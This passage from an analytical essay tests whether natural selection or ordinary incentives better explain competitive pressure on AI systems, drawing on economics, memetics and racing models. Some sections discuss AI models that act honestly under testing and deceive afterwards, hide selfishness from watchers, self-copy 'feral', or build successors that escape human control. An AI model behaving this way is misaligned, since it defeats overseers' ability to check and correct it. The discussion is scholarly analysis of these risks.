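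Yudkowsky is convincing about complex adaptations, but his essay has no data on how closely companies resemble the ones they descend from. Former employees of disk drive makers founded new firms using their old employers' know-how, which suggests that the resemblance is sometimes strong. Yudkowsky also says little about imitation. One reader objected that a successful corporate idea can spread without anything like reproduction, and another replied that American manufacturers took decades to adopt proven quality control methods, if they adopted them at all.

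The objection that matters most for AI came from a third reader, who argued that selection can be dangerous without building anything complex. For example, if every machine in a large population of tiny self-copying machines had a switch that stopped it from copying forever, the descendants of one machine with a broken switch could take over after a single round of selection.

Flattery may be more like the broken switch than an intricate adaptation, because it varies by degree and a market could favor more of it in one round. Behaving honestly during tests and deceptively afterward is a more complicated ability, and by Yudkowsky's reasoning, a few rounds of market competition would be very unlikely to build it from nothing. Training could build it, because it adjusts a model's weights over a huge number of examples, and customers' choices could then spread it.

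Yudkowsky's objection about poor inheritance doesn't apply to copies of a model's weights, because the copies are exact. But selection requires variation, which exact copies lack, and a retrained successor may keep only some of the original's behavior.

### From factories to AI companies

Evidence from manufacturing is a useful starting point for estimates about AI. Among surviving manufacturers, shifts of business between firms usually account for about a tenth of productivity growth or less, even though productivity helps almost any firm. Flattery is much less certain to help an AI company, since some customers dislike it. So without other evidence, we should expect users moving between AI companies to account for a small part of any rise in flattery, and changes that companies make to their own assistants to account for most of it. Three differences between the industries could make that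 estimate wrong.

First, investors can keep a loss-making AI company growing for years, whereas a manufacturer that loses money for long usually has to shrink or close. Even among manufacturers, though, profit is a poor predictor of growth. Few AI companies will close while investors keep funding them, so a study of that period will find that exit contributes almost nothing. If investors then lose confidence, several companies might close within months. The American evidence that selection is stronger in slumps is a reason to measure selection among AI companies over both a boom and a bust.

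The second is how easily customers can switch, which probably makes selection faster in AI. A factory often has to install machines and train workers to take customers from a rival, while someone who dislikes a chatbot can try another one the same evening. Suppose a blunt assistant and a flattering rival start with the same number of users, and each month only 2% of the blunt assistant's users switch to the rival, while none go the other way. After three years, the rival would have about 76% of their combined users. Few factories gain share that quickly. Businesses that have built their software around one company's model can't leave so easily, so a study should count them separately from people who chat for free.

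The third is the number of competitors. Bottazzi and colleagues generally left out industries with fewer than 100 firms in any year, but only a few companies make the leading AI models. With so few, a single event can determine the result. For example, four companies might each have a quarter of all users, with two of them flattering (scores of 0.6) and two blunt (0.2). If a phone maker installs one flattering company's assistant, and that company gains ten percentage points of the market from the blunt ones, average flattery rises by 0.04. If the phone maker had instead chosen a blunt company, and it had gained ten points from the flattering ones, the average would have fallen by 0.04. Neither result would be evidence about whether users like flattery.

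Economists who study factories can compare thousands of firms, so such accidents average out. A researcher studying AI companies would have to examine each large shift separately, or study a part of the industry with many more competitors, such as small companion apps.

Researchers also need to choose which trait to measure as carefully as they do in studies of factories. Users may choose an assistant for its price, speed or tone rather than its accuracy, just as people buying bread may care more about the loaf than about how many a worker can bake. Finding no link between accuracy and growth therefore doesn't show that the market isn't selecting. Researchers should compare assistants that the same people might choose, since a lawyer's research assistant and a teenager's companion app hardly compete.

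## Comparing the record of memetics

Economists can measure selection among firms because governments have collected data on thousands of them for decades. Memetics, the best-known attempt to extend Darwin's theory to culture, had no such data when it started. Its supporters expected it to become a science, but most researchers who study cultural evolution now don't use it.

### A second replicator

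Richard Dawkins coined the word *meme* in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a belief. He suggested that an idea can become common because it spreads well, whether or not it helps the people who hold it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later used memes in his theories of consciousness and religion.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore developed the idea most fully in *The Meme Machine* (1999). In her view, genes were the first replicator, and memes became the second once human ancestors could imitate sounds and actions. Her core definition of a meme, given in *Gene and Meme* (2018), is "that which is imitated". She thinks memes at first helped their carriers have children, but people later became such good imitators that religions and ideologies could spread even when they left their followers with fewer children.

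Blackmore expects successful memes to benefit themselves in ways that harm people, and Hendrycks expects the same of successful AI systems. Blackmore's claim is bolder than those of most theories of culture.

The online *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005 and closed for lack of good submissions. Chvaja (2020), in *Why Did Memetics Fail?*, counts only 41 original studies in it. He also mentions Kate Distin, who published *The Selfish Meme* in 2005 but kept the word "meme" out of the main text of her next book, *Cultural Evolution*, because she thought most people wouldn't accept it.

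### Edmonds's challenges and his verdict

Bruce Edmonds (2002), in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics*, warned that the field would become a footnote in the history of science unless it produced usable results. He was one of the journal's editors and called himself a "memetic agnostic". He asked his colleagues for three things:

1. **A conclusive case study.** It had to identify something physical that people copy faithfully, in unbroken lineages long enough for adaptation. Success had to correlate with specific advantages, and the numbers had to fit population genetics, including the Price equation. Edmonds recommended modest subjects. Lawyers, for example, copy phrases that have succeeded in court word for word, so that no judge can read them differently.
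2. **A testable theory of when memetics helps.** People pass on the fact that the 192 bus goes from Stockport to Manchester because it is true and useful, so memes add nothing to the explanation. A nursery rhyme may spread because it is easy to remember, although almost any rhythmic words would send a child to sleep. Edmonds wanted a theory that could tell such cases apart in advance.
3. **A simulation.** Imitation and evolution had to emerge among believable individuals, without the programmer building them in.

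Three years later, in the journal's last issue, Edmonds concluded that memetics had failed. *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About? (2015)* quotes his distinction between broad and narrow memetics. Broad memetics models communication with evolutionary methods and doesn't need a close analogy with genes. It survived under other names. Narrow memetics depends on the analogy and had produced no substantive results. Edmonds complained that memeticists had tried to explain religion and consciousness before they had evidence or detailed causal models. He also objected that describing something in evolutionary terms doesn't show that it evolves.

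One part of his case was weak. He had plotted how many papers in Google Scholar used the term, and the number seemed to fall steeply after 2001. Tim Tyler repeated the search in November 2008 and found an increase every year from 1990 to 2006. He explains that Google Scholar takes time to index new papers, so such plots always undercount the most recent years. His explanation is convincing, but a count of mentions includes critics and is weak evidence of results. In *Why is there still no science of memes?*, Blackmore claimed that research in robotics, neuroscience and animal behavior had confirmed several predictions, but she too wondered why no thriving science had followed.

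### Why memetics stalled

Memeticists never agreed on what a meme is. Chvaja divides most of them into two camps. One defined memes as mental representations or patterns of neural firing. The other defined them as pots, songs and written words, partly because researchers can count objects. Suppose someone hears a joke and retells it in different words. A researcher in the first camp may record a faithful copy of one meme, while a researcher in the second records a new meme. The two will disagree about how accurately people copy jokes, and more data won't resolve the disagreement.

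Blackmore answered that Darwin had managed without knowing about genes. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a complete theory of memes before research starts. But Darwin could count pigeons and their young, and memeticists also need something they can count.

Without an agreed unit, nobody could measure a meme's fitness apart from its success, so explanations tended to come after a meme had spread. Richard Brodie, for instance, proposed that memes succeed by appealing to anger, fear, hunger or lust. Nearly every popular idea appeals to at least one of these, but so do thousands of forgotten advertisements. A fair test would rate new ideas for emotional appeal before any of them had spread.

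Chvaja attributes the failure of memetics to how it began. Dawkins had argued that selection acts on genes rather than on groups, and his followers assumed that culture must have discrete units too. They also insisted that memes spread independently of their carriers' reproductive success, which committed them to proving that memes exist as separate replicators. Scholars who treated the ability to learn from others as an ordinary biological adaptation could skip that debate and derive predictions. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two research programs that differed in many other ways.

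### Rebuilding ideas instead of copying them

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people mostly don't copy ideas. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a child learning the word "dog". She can imitate the sound, but she can't observe the meaning, so she has to work out from a few cases that the word covers all dogs, rather than only terriers or all four-legged animals.

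Culture can stay stable even when people copy inaccurately, because they correct errors. If a lecturer misspells a word on the board, a student who merely copied would pass the error on, but most students write the correct spelling because they already know it.

Claidière and colleagues call this *cultural attraction*. People change what they receive, and if they tend to change it in the same direction, different starting points converge on the same result. The cause can be biological. Human color vision makes some reds stand out, so children who see different samples of "red" end up with similar ideas of it. Meanings of "crimson" vary more because vision constrains them less. Attraction can also come from the surroundings, as when fishermen adapt their hooks to the local fish.

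In a simple example with invented numbers, a folk tale has a happy and a sad version, and each teller passes it to one listener. Of those who hear the happy version, 90% retell it as happy. Of those who hear the sad version, 30% change it to the happy one. If everyone starts with the sad version, the happy share rises to 30%, then 48%, then 59%, and approaches 75%. If everyone starts with the happy version, the share falls toward the same 75%. Selection plays no part, because each teller has one listener whichever version they tell, so the whole change comes from how people retell the story.

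Claidière and colleagues propose nested categories. The widest covers any population of varied items. Within it are populations whose present makeup depends largely on their past makeup, and within those are populations that also meet Lewontin's conditions. The narrowest category contains populations with true replicators, and memeticists place all of culture there. Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction, so a researcher who finds that a custom has spread must still establish whether selection caused it.

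No observation could count against their proposal, just as none could count against the broadest definitions of selection. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* points out that, on the 2014 account, attraction covers every instance of cultural change. Narrower claims can be tested. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, argues that culture spreads less through imitation and teaching than through argument, deliberate communication and people's judgments about whom to trust. Someone could show that this is wrong for a particular skill or belief.

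### Models and experiments

While memeticists debated what counts as a meme, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson were building mathematical models of how people learn from one another. Their program, which began in 1976, became known as *dual-inheritance theory* because people inherit both genes and culture. It requires some resemblance between what people learn and what others already do, but it doesn't require replicators.

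One of its main topics is conformity. Suppose 60% of a village plants maize, and each young farmer asks three random neighbors and does what most of them do. The chance that at least two of the three plant maize is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. The figure rises to 72% in the next generation, even if maize is no better than any other crop. If each farmer instead copied one random neighbor, the expected share would stay at 60%.

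Researchers can test the predictions of such models on volunteers. Chvaja describes experiments by McElreath and colleagues in which people who knew how well others had done imitated the successful ones. When the others had done equally well on average, people imitated the more common strategy. Boyd and Richerson, with Joseph Soltis, used data on how often whole groups die out in New Guinea to estimate that selection among groups takes 500 to 1,000 years to spread a cultural trait. That helps their theory of how large-scale cooperation arose, but it means such selection cannot explain changes that take a decade.

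The success of this program only partly supports explaining cultural change by selection. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, finds that the program's models of specific cultural changes don't assume natural selection of cultural items. He also doubts how much the models add to existing explanations in the fields that study those changes.

Other researchers use *transmission chains*, which work like the children's game of telephone. Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Robin Dunbar found in 2006 that gossip survives such a chain better than information that isn't about people's relationships. In 2001, Whiten had reviewed memetics for a newspaper under the headline *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*.

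In 2008, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught volunteers invented words for pictures of moving shapes. Each person's answers on a test became the next person's lesson. As the languages passed through ten people, they became easier to learn, though nobody was trying to improve them. Each step had only one learner, so whole languages never competed for speakers. Individual words may have competed for a place in memory, but the experiment shows that something can come to look well designed through small changes made by its users.

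### Copying on Facebook

*Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) is the study closest to what Edmonds had asked for. It traced 4,087 memes through more than 460 million Facebook posts made between April 2009 and October 2011. Facebook had no "share" button for these posts yet, so people spread them by copying the text into their own status, sometimes editing it. The researchers linked each post to the most similar earlier post by a friend and counted any new wording as a mutation.

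One meme began, "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", and asked readers to post it for the rest of the day. People copied its most popular version more than 470,000 times. About 11% of all copies of the meme contained a change, so a given wording had roughly a 31% chance of staying the same through ten successive copies.

Adamic and colleagues compared the results with a neutral model, the *Yule process*, in which every post is equally likely to be copied and a fixed proportion of copies contain changes. When changes are very rare, the model predicts that the share of variants with exactly *y* copies is 1/(*y*(*y* + 1)). Half the variants would have one copy, and one in 10,000 would have at least 10,000 copies. A meme with 100,000 variants would therefore have about ten that reached 10,000 copies, even though no wording had any advantage. Of the 123 memes with more than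 100,000 variants, 121 fitted a curve of nearly this shape.

Because other processes can produce similar curves, the researchers also tested whether a meme's mutation rate predicted how unequal its variants' popularity was. The prediction was very close when at least 90% of the posts followed a friend's post.

They also found signs of selection. Variants containing "paste if you agree" had on average 2.84 times as many copies as other variants of the same memes. Variants with a taunt like "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who care will" averaged 11 copies, compared with 7 for variants overall. In most cases, the person who added this wording to a meme had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had. Liberals mostly spread the original health care meme, while conservatives spread versions that blamed the government.

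These figures are weaker evidence of selection than a randomized trial would be, because people who add a taunt may also have more friends. The sample also consists almost entirely of posts containing a request to copy them, which most culture lacks. Still, the study meets much of Edmonds's first challenge, since it has a physical text, mostly exact copying, recorded lineages and a test against population genetics. It offers less evidence of sustained adaptation, because the memes did not converge on a best wording and most variants seemed neutral.

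### The case for the meme's-eye view

Maarten Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis have defended the most distinctive part of memetics, the idea that culture can evolve for its own benefit. Their main example is the European witch persecutions, in which courts executed some 40,000 to 50,000 people. Blackmore notes that historians have long asked why the trials kept spreading despite the suffering they caused, and have suggested causes such as poverty and a changing climate.

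Boudry and Hofhuis argue that belief in witchcraft accumulated features that kept the trials going, although nobody designed it for that purpose or gained much from it. People believed that witches met at night, so they assumed every witch knew others, and torture made suspects name others. If each trial led to 1.5 more on average, one trial would lead to about 11 in the sixth round. If each led to only 0.5 more on average, the persecution would soon stop.

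This explanation is better than most memetic ones because it specifies a mechanism, and it suggests a comparison between English and German courts. English courts rarely tortured suspected witches and executed far fewer people than courts in the German states, though they also differed in other ways. But the mechanism doesn't require selection, since a judge who believed in the gatherings had his own reason to demand names. To show selection, historians would need to find courts with different procedures and show that the procedures that produced more trials spread to other courts for that reason.

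### How the argument about AI compares

Hendrycks offers two examples of cultural evolution that have the same weaknesses as memetics. He presents chemistry as a descendant of alchemy that spreads better in the modern world. But, as with web browsers, he doesn't distinguish between better ideas spreading and people changing the ideas they already had. Robert Boyle, for example, practiced alchemy while helping to found chemistry.

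He also calls Nazism a "very powerful propagator" that drove people to give their lives to spread it. The unit is unclear, since "Nazism" covers a party, a government and a collection of older beliefs. The evidence of its power is that it spread. Yet the Nazi Party won under 3% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, and its ideology changed much less in that time than German unemployment did. A memeticist could correctly reply that fitness depends on the environment, but the explanation then depends on the economic crisis, which historians were already studying. After 1933, the state also spread the ideology by force.

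These examples are illustrations, so their failure doesn't refute his argument about AI. The subject itself differs from most of culture in ways that make it easier to study:

| Feature | Memes | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Disputed | Clear for weights and product versions, vague for "designs" |
| Copying | Often reconstruction | Exact for weights, loose for retrained models and imitations |
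| Measuring a trait apart from its success | Seldom done | Possible with tests and randomized trials |
| Records | Rare before social media | Version histories and usage logs, many of them private |
| New variants | Errors, reinterpretation and deliberate changes | Mostly deliberate changes and training |

Researchers with access to recorded model lineages and usage logs could do for AI what Adamic and colleagues did for Facebook status updates. This would be difficult because developers borrow from everyone. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that when improvements pass freely between lineages, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". Engineers also make large changes on purpose, instead of waiting for small random ones. Both points apply to culture as well, and the Facebook study shows that borrowing between lineages need not hide selection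 if researchers can trace each phrase. For AI, they would have to trace training methods and data, which companies often keep secret.

Attraction may be a better model than selection for how assistants come to flatter users. Suppose three assistants with equal numbers of users have flattery scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their makers train them on users' ratings, and each round of training moves every score halfway toward 0.6, the level raters like best. After five rounds, all three scores are within 0.02 of 0.6, and the average has risen from 0.5 to almost 0.6, though no users have switched assistants. The most flattering assistant has become much less flattering. If users had instead been selecting for flattery among assistants with fixed traits, that assistant would have stayed at 0.9 and gained users.

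## Restating the Darwinian argument as an argument about incentives

Companies that train their assistants on users' ratings expect happier users to stay and pay. We can explain the practice by this incentive, without mentioning selection. If we can restate Hendrycks's whole argument in terms of incentives without losing anything, natural selection adds only vocabulary.

Hendrycks makes the Darwinian argument easier to restate in terms of incentives by mixing the two himself. He writes that natural selection "creates incentives for AI agents to act against human interests", and the early steps in his story of how people lose control are ordinary business decisions. Managers hand work to AI agents because the agents cost less than staff. They check the results carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months, and stop checking to save money. Later they give an agent a bank account and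 the power to hire and fire, because one vague instruction takes less effort than many detailed ones.

| Hendrycks's step | The same step as a gain to somebody | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Many different AI agents will exist | Armies, companies and private users pay for systems that suit their own needs | Differences that nobody ordered, such as side effects of training |
| Each generation resembles the last | Reusing what worked is cheaper than starting again | Traits that developers carry forward without noticing |
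| Some agents spread more than others | Buyers choose the system that seems to offer the most for its price | Spread without a buyer, as when a program copies itself |
| Agents with weak constraints do better | A firm profits from an agent that breaks rules if fines are small or detection is unlikely | The claim that such agents spread even if no firm has worked out why they pay |
| People give up oversight | Checking costs time and rarely finds an error | Almost nothing |
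| Systems that are hard to switch off remain | Operators keep a system if removing it would cost more than it saves | The gradual buildup of this trait over many versions |
| Careful developers can't prevent the outcome | A careful firm sees that it would earn more by being careless | The possibility that it refuses, and then shrinks or closes |
| Agents that build their own successors escape human control | People no longer make the choices, so any gains have to be the agents' own | An explanation that works even if the agents have no goals |

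The translation also adds quantities that a regulator could change. Suppose an agent could win its firm a contract worth $10 million by breaking a law that carries a $30 million fine. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the expected fine is $6 million, and the firm gains $4 million on average. If the chance is 40%, the expected fine is $12 million, and the firm does better with an honest agent. A regulator could not work out how much enforcement is enough from Hendrycks's claim that agents with more options do better.

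### Two laboratories and no evolution

Suppose two identical laboratories are building the same kind of system, and each chooses to be either careful or fast. The table shows what a laboratory earns.

| Its own choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 4 | 2 |

If its rival is careful, a laboratory gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, the laboratory gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Both laboratories therefore go fast and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

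Nothing in this game evolves. The laboratories are identical, so there is no variation, and they choose only once, so there are no generations and no inheritance. If each has half the users and both switch from careful to fast, the selection term of the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole change. Yet competition has made both laboratories less careful than they would like. A fine of 1.5 for going fast would prevent this, because a laboratory that went fast would then earn 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, while one that stayed careful would earn 3 and 1.

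The same payoffs can drive selection if laboratories can't change their behavior. Suppose half the laboratories in a large industry are careful and half are fast, each meets rivals at random, and each leaves successors of its own type in proportion to what it earns. Careful laboratories earn 2 on average at first and fast ones earn 3, so the careful share falls from 50% to 40%, 30% and then 21% over three generations. Average earnings across the industry fall from 2.5 to 2.2 over those generations, even though the fitter type is spreading.

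Selection needs some laboratories to be fast already, but choice does not. If every laboratory is careful and none can change, the industry stays careful indefinitely, but if the laboratories can choose, they may all become fast within a week.

### A race between several teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analyze a more detailed game with these rules:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*.
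2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI.
4. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. If *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

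They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The expected loss comes from the extra risk in cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if this is 1 or more.

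Teams are therefore less safe when they have more rivals or more enmity. They are safer when *μ* is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If *μ* = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
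|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team always wins, but the capability of the team behind it limits how safe it can be. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

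In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the case without information, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories now publish test scores with their new models, so they are probably closer to the case where everyone knows how capable each laboratory is.

This model doesn't rely on selection. The teams race once, leave no successors, and never go out of business for being careful. But it assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that only first place counts. Companies that sell assistants can share a market, so the model fits a race to build a transformative AI much better than it fits competition for users who like flattery.

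### War, cars and gradual change

Hendrycks makes an argument of this kind when he discusses institutions. He imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but are certain to lose the war if only the enemy uses them. If the commanders value victory at 1 and loss of control at 0, and expect to win as long as the weapons obey, using the weapons is worth 0.9 to them. They will refuse only if they value defeat at more than 0.9. This argument holds even if they face the choice only once, so it doesn't require successive generations of commanders or weapons.

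Commercial competition can have a similar effect. As imported cars took a growing share of American sales, Ford designed the Pinto in only 25 months. Ford put the gas tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision, and people died in the resulting fires. Competition led Ford to compromise on safety without another company having to replace it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over society's main systems to the point of existential catastrophe. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an openly hostile AI system. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may have less reason to listen to workers. The paper's conclusion attributes the risk to the "natural evolution of current trends and incentives". "Evolution" seems to mean gradual change here, since the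 argument stated in the conclusion doesn't depend on some AI systems leaving more successors than others.

So people can share most of Hendrycks's worries without accepting that AI is under natural selection. Conversely, the political scientist Bagg thinks some version of the Darwinian claim about society is quite likely true, but denies that social scientists would therefore need to change their practices substantially.

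### Blind selection and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems in a competitive market can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks starts from this minimal definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors for a purpose. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as selection in the wild. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding, while breeders who wanted fighting dogs produced those instead.

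Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated. People decided what to build and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations.

Hendrycks argues in his appendix that anyone who accepts that natural selection will occur but considers it weak must show that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there won't be many different ones, and that they will face little competition. Boudry and Friederich don't need to show any of this, because they dispute the direction of selection rather than its strength. For example, if dog breeders compete fiercely to sell the gentlest puppies, they will produce very gentle dogs.

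They also question the language of selfish replicators. People breed cocker spaniels for their floppy ears and fluffy fur because they find them cute. Once we know this, saying that the dogs' genes cleverly manipulate breeders into copying them isn't strictly wrong, but it adds nothing. The gene's point of view is more useful when nobody is choosing. Similarly, if people buy an assistant because it praises them, saying that its "information" has tricked them into spreading it explains nothing more about why it sells.

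However, breeders gave the spaniel floppy ears because people like them, and people like praise too, so domesticated selection could make assistants more flattering without any blind selection. Boudry and Friederich's argument is much stronger against the forecast that AI will seek power, which few customers would want. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army might deliberately select the most lethal systems. Users of assistants have to live with the results of selection that the company controls.

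Hendrycks replies that people can't select against a trait they can't see. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because some people behave well only when others are watching. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI that hides its selfishness to survive must already be selfish, so selection hasn't explained where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would also have to be slightly more selfish than the last, with developers never responding effectively.

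Boudry and Friederich are right about where deceptiveness in AI comes from, but less convincing about how it spreads. If training accidentally produced one deceptive system that passed every test, developers could copy it widely, and deceptiveness would become more common without any gradual buildup. They set such cases aside as not Darwinian, though they allow that deceptive AI could still cause a catastrophe.

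They find Hendrycks's forecast of selfishness much more plausible in one case, where AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. Even then, a system intelligent enough to redesign itself might plan its successors as a breeder does, in which case selection wouldn't be blind.

### What aviation and nuclear power show

Boudry and Friederich use two industries to show that competition doesn't have to make a dangerous technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and better engineering, regulation and careful investigation of accidents have made flying much safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the investigation revealed serious security failures, and legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

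The estimated frequency of reactor core damage has fallen over the decades, although early critics of nuclear energy feared that companies racing to sell cheap reactors would let safety standards slip. Nuclear energy now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting major accidents and waste disposal. Some analysts think the rules have become too strict.

These cases show that competition doesn't always reward danger, but they don't separate selection from incentives. Pan Am's bankruptcy removed an airline with poor security, which is selection in favor of safety. The surviving airlines had good reason to improve their own security, which is an incentive. The cases also don't contradict Hendrycks's proposals. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and he reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. He adds that aviation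 regulators learned from crashes, whereas AI regulators should act before a disaster.

Competition for passengers does not always keep aviation safe, even with strict regulators and public accident reports. Boeing hurried to bring out a more fuel-efficient airliner to compete with Airbus, and tested its new control software inadequately. Two of the planes crashed within months of each other, killing 346 people.

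Boudry and Friederich concede two differences between these industries and AI:

- **Range of uses.** A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand well, such as losing its coolant. Advanced AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways, from helping someone build a biological weapon to concentrating political power, and regulators may not think of them all in time.
- **Opacity.** Engineers know how reactors and airplanes work, but often can't explain or predict what a neural network does.

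They don't think either difference would make AI selfish. A system with many uses will face many kinds of tests, and people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But their own potato example shows why opacity matters. Breeders who selected potatoes for other qualities sometimes got poisonous ones because a dormant gene became active again. A company that selects models for high ratings could similarly get a trait it neither wanted nor tested for.

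The harm from flattery is also harder to trace than the harm from poor air safety. Plane crashes make the news, and passengers can avoid the airline. A user who makes a bad investment after an assistant praises the idea may blame the market and recommend the assistant to a friend.

### When the careful disappear

The incentive account assumes that somebody responds to a gain. Selection can work even if nobody does, because a firm with a profitable habit can expand and pass the habit on without learning why it did well.

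However, an outcome that nobody intends is not enough to show selection. Hendrycks cites Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which a city can become highly segregated even though every resident would like some diversity. The residents act on their own preferences, and no group outbreeds or replaces another. A better sign of selection is that the trait that brings success spreads even though people don't know which trait it is.

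On the incentive account, good intentions fail because careful developers give in to temptation, whereas on the selection account, others will replace even the developers who resist. Telling developers to be more responsible might help with the first problem, but it would do little about the second.

*Military–economic adaptationism*, a theory of how technology shapes society, holds that economic and military competition limits which social and technical arrangements can last. How much room it leaves for human choice depends on the scale. A historian who studies one laboratory will find people arguing about what to build and sometimes deciding against it. Someone who compares many countries over a century may find that those that gave up useful weapons or industries lost ground. In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, Bertram proposes something similar for whole societies.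 When states fight or compete economically, those with more advanced technology are more likely to survive. The argument doesn't require rulers to value progress, because those who neglect technology are more likely to lose their states.

How much this matters for AI depends on how quickly replacement happens. Suppose ten laboratories start at the same size. Nine would never cut corners, whatever the incentive, and they grow by 10% a year. The tenth cuts corners and grows by 30% a year. Its share of the industry rises from 10% to 37% after ten years and 76% after twenty. Most of the industry is then careless, even though no laboratory has changed its behavior. But this result depends on the difference in growth lasting two decades, and evidence from manufacturing suggests that a single advantage rarely has such a large and lasting effect on growth.

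In the meantime, the careful laboratories may change their minds. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that intended to work free of financial pressure. In 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure to raise the money it needed to keep up with richer rivals. Several of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which also came to believe it had to sell products. Both organizations adapted to competition rather than disappearing because of their principles, as the incentive account would predict.

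The companies may well have adapted because they would otherwise have fallen behind, which would make the threat of selection the cause. But fear of falling behind is itself an incentive, and it can change what a company does even if the danger is smaller than its managers believe.

### The 2026 policy change and calls to slow down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models become more capable. A rewritten version took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

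This closely resembles the race in which every team knows the others' capabilities, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. It also fits the incentive account better than the selection account, because the company changed its own rules and didn't have to be replaced by a less careful one. But this is only one decision, and a written policy doesn't show what the company would have done under the old rules once a pause became expensive.

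In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

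The game with two laboratories helps explain why competitors would say this. Each earns 2 when both are fast and 3 when both are careful, so each wants an agreement but would lose by slowing down alone. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own but called for coordination on pace, where it could lose much more by acting alone.

A few days later, as ETV Bharat reported, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. This case fits the simple game less well, because in the game a laboratory that slows down alone earns less. A defender of the incentive account could say that Meta feared lawsuits or embarrassment more than the cost of a delay. That may be correct, but if we infer what a company gains only from what it does, the account will fit every decision, and "firms do what pays"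 will be as circular as "the fittest systems spread".

As with fitness, the remedy is to estimate the gains beforehand. An analyst could write down how much a three-month delay would cost a company in sales and investment, and how much it would lower the expected cost of an accident. If companies regularly delayed releases when these estimates favored going ahead, that would be strong evidence against the incentive account.

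The September statements provide almost no evidence about selection. If selection is occurring, companies that actually slow down should lose users, staff or funding to companies that don't, and nobody could have seen that within a few weeks.

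## Deriving predictions that only a selection account makes

Defenders of the selection account can never be wrong if they wait for the result before deciding what selection favored. Suppose a company slows down, and a year later it has lost a tenth of its users. Defenders can say that competition punishes caution. If the company has gained users instead, they can say that competition rewards trustworthy systems. Likewise, they can say that the market "selected for danger" if AI turns out unsafe, or "selected for safety" if it turns out safe.

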